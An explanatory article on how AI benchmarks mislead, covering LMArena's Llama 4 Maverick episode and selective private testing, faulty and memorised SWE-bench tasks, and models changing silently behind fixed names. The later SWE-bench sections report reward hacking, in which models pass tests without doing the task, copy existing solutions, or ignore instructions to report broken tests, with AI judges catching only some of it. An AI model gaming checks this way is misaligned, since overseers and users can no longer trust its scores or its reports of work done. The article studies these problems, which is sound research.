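$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

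Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Two models that were never paired with each other can still get comparable ratings if both were paired with some of the same models.

Score differences at the top are small. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 23 November 2026, with 1527 points. The model in 18th place had 1490, and by the formula the leader would beat it in only 55% of votes. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, so a gain of a few points can move a model up several places.

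### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta used LMArena to promote Maverick, the middle model of the Llama 4 family. It announced a score of 1417, enough for second place, for "an experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model. Interconnects called the promoted results "fake" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model that produced them.

LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which stood in 32nd place by 12 April, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it ranked behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. LMArena's style control option adjusts ratings for features such as the length and formatting of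 replies. With it switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model "was a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was "chat optimized", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. According to the same report, the submission did not explicitly break LMArena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality that users saw on early problems at the services hosting the model.

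Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was blunter when he left the company. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models ...". LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had little reason to protect Meta, but his account is consistent with what Meta's own announcement said about LMArena.

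The downloadable Maverick was better than its 32nd place on LMArena suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. LMArena's ranking also had oddities, such as placing the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as The Decoder points out. Maverick was a capable model, but its promotion was misleading because it used a different model's score.

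### The private tests behind the leaderboard

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried many versions besides the experimental Maverick. They combined several sources covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say its experience there prompted the study.

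LMArena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names, see the ratings and withdraw any version they did not want to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified these models using about 5,800 random contests collected between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. It attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta variants on LMArena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify their maker, but LMArena's published reply does not dispute them. The abstract of the paper's conference version no longer names Meta and refers instead to one provider that tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that ranked second.

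The researchers also tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### The best of 27 equal variants

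The 17-point gap between the two identical copies was due to chance. Each rating had a 95% margin of about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of that size is unremarkable. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from the chance error.

Suppose a developer tests *N* variants that are all equally good, with true rating *R*, and the errors in their measured ratings are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard error σ. The expected rating of the highest scorer is

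$$E[\text{best}] = R + d_N\,\sigma, \qquad d_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single error is below *x*. The integral gives the average value of the largest error. Any of the *N* variants can have the largest error *x*, and the other *N* − 1 errors must all be below it. For 27 variants, $d_N$ is about 2.0, so the developer's published rating will on average be about two standard errors too high, even though all the variants are equally good.

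For a model that wins about half of its *n* votes, the standard error of its share of wins is 0.5/√*n*. Near an even match, each rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a standard error of about 347/√*n* rating points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. This formula slightly understates the error. For the leading model in September 2026, with 27,189 votes, it gives a 95% margin of about 4 points, while IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists a margin of 5 for that week.

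| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Expected excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

Most of the benefit of testing multiple variants comes from the first ten or so. A 13-point gain would have moved a model from 18th place to a tie with seventh in the November 2026 ranking. If each of 27 variants received only as many votes as the copies of Aya-Vision-8B did, the best score would be about 22 points too high.

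Real variants would depart from these figures in several ways. The most important is that they usually differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's published rating will exceed the group's average by about $d_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, but only part of that is error:

$$\text{expected overstatement} = d_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With a standard error of 6.3 points and true ratings that vary by 20, the top scorer of 27 variants would score about 42 points above average, of which about 38 would be real and 4 would be luck. The overstatement also shrinks if the variants' errors are correlated, for instance because they share opponents, or if the developer chooses partly on other grounds, such as cost. It grows if the developer chooses after only a few hundred votes.

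Votes cast after the winner is chosen dilute the error. If the winner's first 3,000 votes stay in the calculation and 2,000 new ones arrive, the expected excess in its score falls from 13 points to about 8. Once the total reaches 27,000 votes, the excess is less than 2 points. Selection by luck therefore mostly distorts the ranking during launch week, when newspapers report it.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

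Private testing also gives a developer data. Visitors' prompts pass through the servers that host the model, so a company that hosts its own models can keep every prompt sent to them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days LMArena included a single model from Google or OpenAI in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

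Old prompts are a good guide to new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of one of Cohere's small models, with equal amounts of training but different shares of LMArena data. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's replies with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena's users.

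| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the academic test MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. The training did teach the model little that MMLU measures, but there is little reason to expect practice at answering people's requests to teach it more history or law. A test of open-ended requests from a different group of users would have been more informative. GPT-4o may also reward the same superficial features as human voters, or other features that those voters would not care about.

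The researchers' last complaint is that LMArena stopped showing many models. Of 243 models, they count 205 that had all but disappeared from contests, while the official list of retired models has only 47. Removing models can distort the ratings of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same, but users' prompts change. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% in under two years. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through produced a completely different final ranking.

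### LMArena's reply and its new rules

LMArena (now Arena) disputed most of this in a reply. It said that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the doubled win rate is weak evidence about the leaderboard. That is a fair criticism of the reported size of the effect, though ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the leaderboard's rankings.

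LMArena also disputes the study's figure for open models' share of the leaderboard, but this disagreement is mostly about definitions. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and says the study put it at 8.8%. The study's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives almost 39%.

The main disagreement is about how much private testing raises a rating. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers let the simulated scores vary. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, the best of 50 identical variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table above. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical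 note on Singh and colleagues' simulation, adds that the study mixed real differences between variants with chance error, and that only chance error is a problem.

LMArena is right that a gain of 50 or 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences between variants. But it calls an 11-point effect minimal, even though 11 points can separate several places on its own leaderboard. It also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick holding second place that same month.

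LMArena (2025) revised its policy on 27 May. The leaderboard now lists only models that the public can use. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena marks the rating "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and, from July, all the votes behind the public ratings, so that anyone can recalculate them. It did not accept the study's two main proposals, to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants, for example at three. A developer can still test ten variants, publish the best and avoid the provisional label. If the variants are equally good, the expected gain is about 10 points.

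Publishing every result would not remove the incentive to submit many models either. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can improve its chance of first place by openly submitting copies of the same model, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Ratings are partly luck, so each copy gives the developer another chance at a high one. The paper proposes making each developer rank its own models. Where the votes contradict that ranking, all the models concerned get the lowest of their ratings, so a copy gains nothing from a lucky high rating.

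LMArena now also has a financial interest in its relations with developers. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and it sells detailed evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Publishing the votes makes it harder for LMArena to favour a customer when it calculates the rankings, but it reveals nothing about the private tests.

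### When choosing the best version is legitimate

LMArena defends letting developers test several models before release on the grounds that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." Every developer has to choose among several candidates for release, and the votes of thousands of people are a sensible basis for the choice. Customers benefit from the testing if the chosen version really is better and is the one they get. Reiter objects that publishing the score of the luckiest variant is like running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result.

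LMArena describes the part of the winner's lead that reflects real differences between variants, Reiter describes the part that comes from luck, and the formula for unequal variants separates the two. LMArena's description is more accurate when the real differences are large and there are thousands of votes, because nearly all of the lead is then real, while Reiter's is more accurate when the variants are nearly identical and votes are few. The developer can remove the luck from the rating by using one set of votes to choose the variant and a new set to rate it. LMArena's provisional label partly does this by delaying a firm rating until new votes arrive.

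Developers who downloaded Maverick did not get the experimental version that voters had scored, so the score did not measure the model they had. Collecting new votes would not have fixed this, because voters probably did prefer the experimental version to the downloadable one, and more votes would have confirmed that.

The case is harder when a company tunes a model to please voters and then releases it unchanged. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". For a chat assistant this is partly true, since a clear layout and a friendly tone make answers more useful to many people. The experimental Maverick fell only three places under style control, so length and formatting do not explain all of its appeal. However, the adjustment may miss other aspects of style, such as tone.

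Voters' preferences are a limited guide to a model's value for other uses. Singh and colleagues note that LMArena's users lean towards software developers, and that it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Voters may also prefer a confident wrong answer if they cannot check it. A company that tunes a model for these voters can expect its rating to rise faster than its usefulness to, say, a law firm that needs accurate summaries of long contracts. By the definition used here, the part of the rise that usefulness does not match is benchmark gaming, even if every vote is sincere and the company releases the same model it tested.

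## Faulty tests and shortcut solutions in the SWE-bench benchmarks

Coding benchmarks run a model's code to check whether it works, so their scores do not depend on voters' tastes. From 2024 the standard one was SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI and Anthropic included its scores among the main results they reported for new models. But a coding benchmark is only as good as its tests, and programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own work, without expecting anyone to use them to grade other people's solutions.

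### How a bug report becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench from the public records of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in messages called issues. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, which often includes new tests to check that the change works.

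The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests and kept only tasks where at least one test failed without the human fix and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human fix. The code averages 438,000 lines. The model must write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix but passed after it, along with tests that passed both before and after. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The human fixes are mostly small, averaging 33 lines.

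The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Most models did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones, which Jimenez and colleagues took as a sign that models were unlikely to cheat by recalling later versions of the code. But Claude 2 solved under 5% of the tasks even when the researchers gave it the right files to edit, so there were very few successes that memorisation could have explained.

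Jimenez and colleagues also considered it a strength that a model could solve a task differently from the human programmer. The tests limit this freedom because they come from the same pull request as the human fix. They may depend on names or messages that the programmer made up and that do not appear in the issue.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its risk assessments to track how well models could work without supervision, but it worried that faulty tasks would make models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user notices that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, the model's code has to display a warning worded exactly as the project's programmers agreed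 in a discussion the model cannot see.

OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, more often because of the tests (61.1% of tasks) than because of the issue (38.3%). About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them, including as many of the longest ones as possible.

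OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best harness tried, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Easier tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if OpenAI had mainly removed impossible tasks. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

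### The February 2026 audit

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI judged 82 of these tasks (59.4%) so faulty that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

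| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to make pylint use type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects) when it draws diagrams. The human programmer's fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue description. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails because the tests crash before they check anything.

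The tests for one task from sympy, a mathematics library, are too wide. The original pull request fixed three separate faults in one function, and the tests check all three, but the task description covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

Three reviewers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. They had to imagine valid solutions that the tests might reject, and they were not necessarily experts in the project. By 2026 OpenAI could examine many failed attempts by a capable model, which probably made such faults much easier to spot.

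The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, where faulty tests should be most common. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests probably do not reject valid solutions very often, but they may be too lenient and accept incorrect ones. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can check the verdicts or recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks. By contrast, OpenAI released all the reviewers' ratings in 2024.

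### Fixes that models had memorised

Faulty tasks favour a model trained on the human fix, because the fix contains details that the task description lacks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the website-building toolkit Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

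To find out how widespread memorisation was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, human fix and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

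All three models could recite some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced one from a fragment of the task description. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a code comment from the fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix, including the exact line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

OpenAI did not report for how many tasks each model could recite the fix, or how much lower its score would be without those tasks. Its evidence therefore does not fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. When Anthropic checked for copied fixes, most of Claude Mythos Preview's lead remained, which is evidence against OpenAI's conclusion.

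### What a score above 83.6% suggests

A model that fails all 82 faulty tasks and solves all the others scores

$$1 - \frac{82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The best score at the time of the audit was just below this ceiling. By September 2026, leading models were scoring between 80% and 95%, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for AI coding. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

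Memorisation is only one possible explanation for this. Some of the 82 tasks may be merely hard. OpenAI selected them because o3 did not solve them *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them in some of its 64 runs. A thorough programmer reading the faulty sympy function might notice and fix all three faults without instructions. A model can also guess a name from the project's naming conventions.

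Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, used 35 published runs to measure how much missing names matter on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. When tests depended on a name or path that the description did not state and nobody could reasonably infer, sections of code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar sections without the problem. Some attempts therefore passed despite requirements that looked impossible, although memory may account for some of these successes.

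A model may also have learned a lot about the software without memorising the answer. GPT-5.2 recalled the kind of fact about Django that appears in release notes and that an experienced Django programmer might know. That knowledge helps a customer who works with Django, but not one whose code is private.

Some developers also tested their models on fewer than 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because some tasks would not run reliably. Even if all 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's test were faulty, the ceiling would rise only to 87.6%. Later Anthropic models were tested on all 500, so omitted tasks cannot explain their scores.

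A score of 95% is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, but not proof of it. The faulty tasks do make high scores harder to compare. When the best models solved a third of the benchmark, the faulty tasks lowered all their scores by about the same amount, so comparisons between them were unaffected. A model that already solves nearly all the sound tasks can improve its score only on the faulty ones, by remembering or guessing what the human programmer did.

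Ding's results suggest that this distorts the scores more than the ranking. The models kept their order on SWE-Milestone when Ding removed the affected tests, even though those tests favoured models that reproduced the original names. This may not apply to Verified, which has few sound tasks left that models still fail, whereas SWE-Milestone had plenty.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, the data company behind GSM1k. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would also track the benchmark.

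Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, with fixes that average 107 lines across four files. The 731 public tasks come from projects with licences that require anyone who reuses the code to share their own code on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would deter AI companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks use private code from start-ups, and Scale AI keeps the remaining 858 for its own use. Its staff clarified the tasks by rewriting the descriptions and adding a list of requirements to each.

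At first Pro looked much harder than Verified. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on Pro's public tasks, while the best models scored over 70% on Verified. GPT-5 dropped to 14.9% on the private tasks, which use start-ups' code, and Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% to 17.8%. By the standard error formula, GPT-5's drop is too large to be chance, but Opus 4.1's could be. Scale AI sees the private tasks as a better measure of how models handle unfamiliar code. However, nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, as Scale AI's researchers did for GSM1k, so the private tasks may also simply be harder.

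OpenAI recommended Pro mainly because it seemed less contaminated. When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. This advantage looked less secure by April, when, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a footnote to its Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

An independent reviewer audited 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks with Claude's help and, the day after OpenAI's recommendation, warned that Pro was much worse than Verified. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to allow registration without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. For another task, the tests came from a buggy version of the project, so a correct solution would fail.

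OpenAI then audited Pro and published the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five software engineers assessed each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

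The audit found the same two kinds of faulty test as in Verified, along with tests that were too lenient and misleading task descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice to use Pro. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers but did not recommend a replacement.

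The ceiling calculation for Pro has to leave out tasks whose main fault is lenient tests, because those tests raise scores. The AI agents put these tasks at 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers at 9.4%. The remaining faulty tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark, may reject valid solutions, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 75% to 77%. Developers have already reported higher scores, and Morph lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The explanations for high scores on Verified also apply to Pro.

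OpenAI also pointed out that the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That comparison overstates how much models improved. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at the benchmark's launch, but Scale AI's current table lists it at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. A likely reason is that Scale AI now allows most models 250 steps per task and unlimited spending, whereas it limited some earlier runs to 50 steps and a fixed budget. Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.3% in Anthropic's own harness, according to the comparison site Wombatech.

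OpenAI had a commercial reason to turn against Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on one version of the benchmark and between 64 and 84 on other coding tests. OpenAI also published the audit in the week it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. But others had already found similar faults. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly, and its page on the benchmark does not mention the audit.

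One of the earlier critics was Datacurve, a start-up that published a rival benchmark in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen Pro tasks and had an AI judge decide whether each solution was correct. VentureBeat reports that Pro's grader rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, and that about a third of its verdicts were wrong. These figures are consistent only if both percentages are shares of all attempts, in which case the grader's errors lowered the average score by about 15 points.

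### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model can also pass by taking a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing what the task asks, which researchers call reward hacking. Unlike contamination, it happens during the test and can raise a score even if the model has never seen the task. Benchmarks for agents (models that work through many steps with tools) have repeatedly proved vulnerable to it.

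Datacurve's audit gives a rough idea of how much copying affects scores. The judge found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had copied an existing solution in more than 12% of their attempts at Pro tasks. These attempts made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. Google's Gemini models copied in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. If a model scores 60% and 18% of its passes are copied, copying accounts for up to 11 points of its score. The true effect is probably smaller, since the model might have solved some of those tasks by itself. The percentages are uncertain because Datacurve audited about 90 attempts per model, used no human reviewers and has a competing product. Even so, a shortcut that only one company's models use will distort comparisons with other companies' models.

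Shortcuts are usually hard to tell from real solutions because both pass the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tasks impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and had a Claude model alter the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same code. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and report the problem if the tests were faulty, so any pass was a shortcut.

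GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. A model might pass a one-off task because it assumed that the test was right and the description wrong, although its instructions ruled this out. That assumption can't explain passes on the conflicting tasks, because no program can satisfy both tests without cheating. On the simpler LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

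More capable models generally took more shortcuts, but not in every family. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 took fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7. The test conditions also mattered a great deal.

| Conditions for GPT-5 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks | Share passed by a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Looser instructions | 66% |
| Strict instructions (the standard setting) | 54% |
| Strict instructions, and the model can end the task by asking for human help | 9% |
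| Tests hidden from the model | near zero |

These rates measure how readily models take a shortcut when one is available, not how much shortcuts add to ordinary SWE-bench scores. Zhong and colleagues let the models read and edit the tests, whereas SWE-bench hides them, and hiding the tests almost eliminated the shortcuts in this experiment. A model also has less reason to take a shortcut when it can solve the task honestly. Other kinds of shortcut can remain when the tests are hidden, such as the copied solutions on Pro. Zhong and colleagues also cite a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, that o3 and other leading models had cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills.

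### The tests that came after Pro

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents three weeks before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions to the tasks. It replaced Pro, one of three tests in the index, with DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that people wrote the DeepSWE problems and tests specially for the benchmark, so models had no earlier human fix to memorise.

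Replacing Pro with DeepSWE altered the index's ranking, although neither model had changed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

DeepSWE stayed in the index for four months. FrontierCode replaced it in October 2026, and a harder version followed in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote its grading criteria to reflect whether they would accept a change into their own code. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, so the best models still have plenty of room to improve.

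Since August, Artificial Analysis has also checked for shortcuts. On Terminal-Bench, another test in the index, an AI judge reads the full record of every passing attempt and changes the score to zero if the model tampered with the grading or got the answer from elsewhere. A model that searches for the answer without finding it and then solves the task itself keeps its points. FrontierCode has its own checks. An AI judge can remove only the shortcuts it detects. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, AI monitors caught 86–89% of shortcuts on the simple problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Newer judges may do better.

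Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail showing how reviewers checked the tasks, what they removed, what unstated details the tests require and how the benchmark's makers limited leaks. The same would apply to developers' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE without saying what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

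An audit trail would be especially useful for FrontierCode because its tasks are not public. Secrecy makes them harder to memorise, but it also prevents the kind of outside review that exposed the faults in Pro. The reviewer who warned about Pro in February could do so because anyone could download its tasks and read the tests.

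## How a model in use can change without notice

Even an accurate score goes out of date if the provider changes the model or the software around it. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed such changes, some only after weeks of complaints.

### What can change behind a fixed name

A provider can change any part of the process that produces an answer and keep the same model name. The provider's software selects a model, a server and a reasoning-effort setting, then sends the model text. In a chat product, that text includes the user's message, the earlier conversation and a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see). The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

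| What changes | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training alters the probability of every word, so ability, tone and willingness to answer can all shift |
| Version behind an alias | The customer gets a different model, with its own strengths and habits |
| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding can reverse the order of two almost equally probable words, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word |
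| Routing | Some requests go to a weaker model, or to a server set up for other work |
| Reasoning effort | The model works through less of the problem, which matters most on hard tasks |
| System prompt | A new instruction, for example about length, affects every answer |
| Handling of earlier conversation | The software drops or shortens old messages, so the model loses what they contained |
| Faults in serving software | The software picks a word to which the model gave a very low probability, or discards the most probable one |

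Lower reasoning effort, a new system prompt, a shortened conversation or a serving fault can make a model's answers worse without changing its weights. The provider can then truthfully say that the model has not changed.

Providers do announce many changes. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, which developers reached through the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the update "Not a huge change". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), "GPT-6" in ChatGPT has meant three models since October. Paying customers get GPT-6 Sol, users of the free and cheapest plans get GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI discloses this, but a free user who has read about Astra's scores and then tries "GPT-6" is using Luna.

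InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes complaints on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hands parts of a job to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect. Users can see this only if they turn on detailed logging.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

By the summer of 2023, many regular users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time, and set the temperature to 0.1 to keep random variation low.

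| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count the "happy numbers" (defined by a rule about squared digits) in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code, with any text around it removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answer medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
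| Give an opinion on a poll question | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answer a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% |

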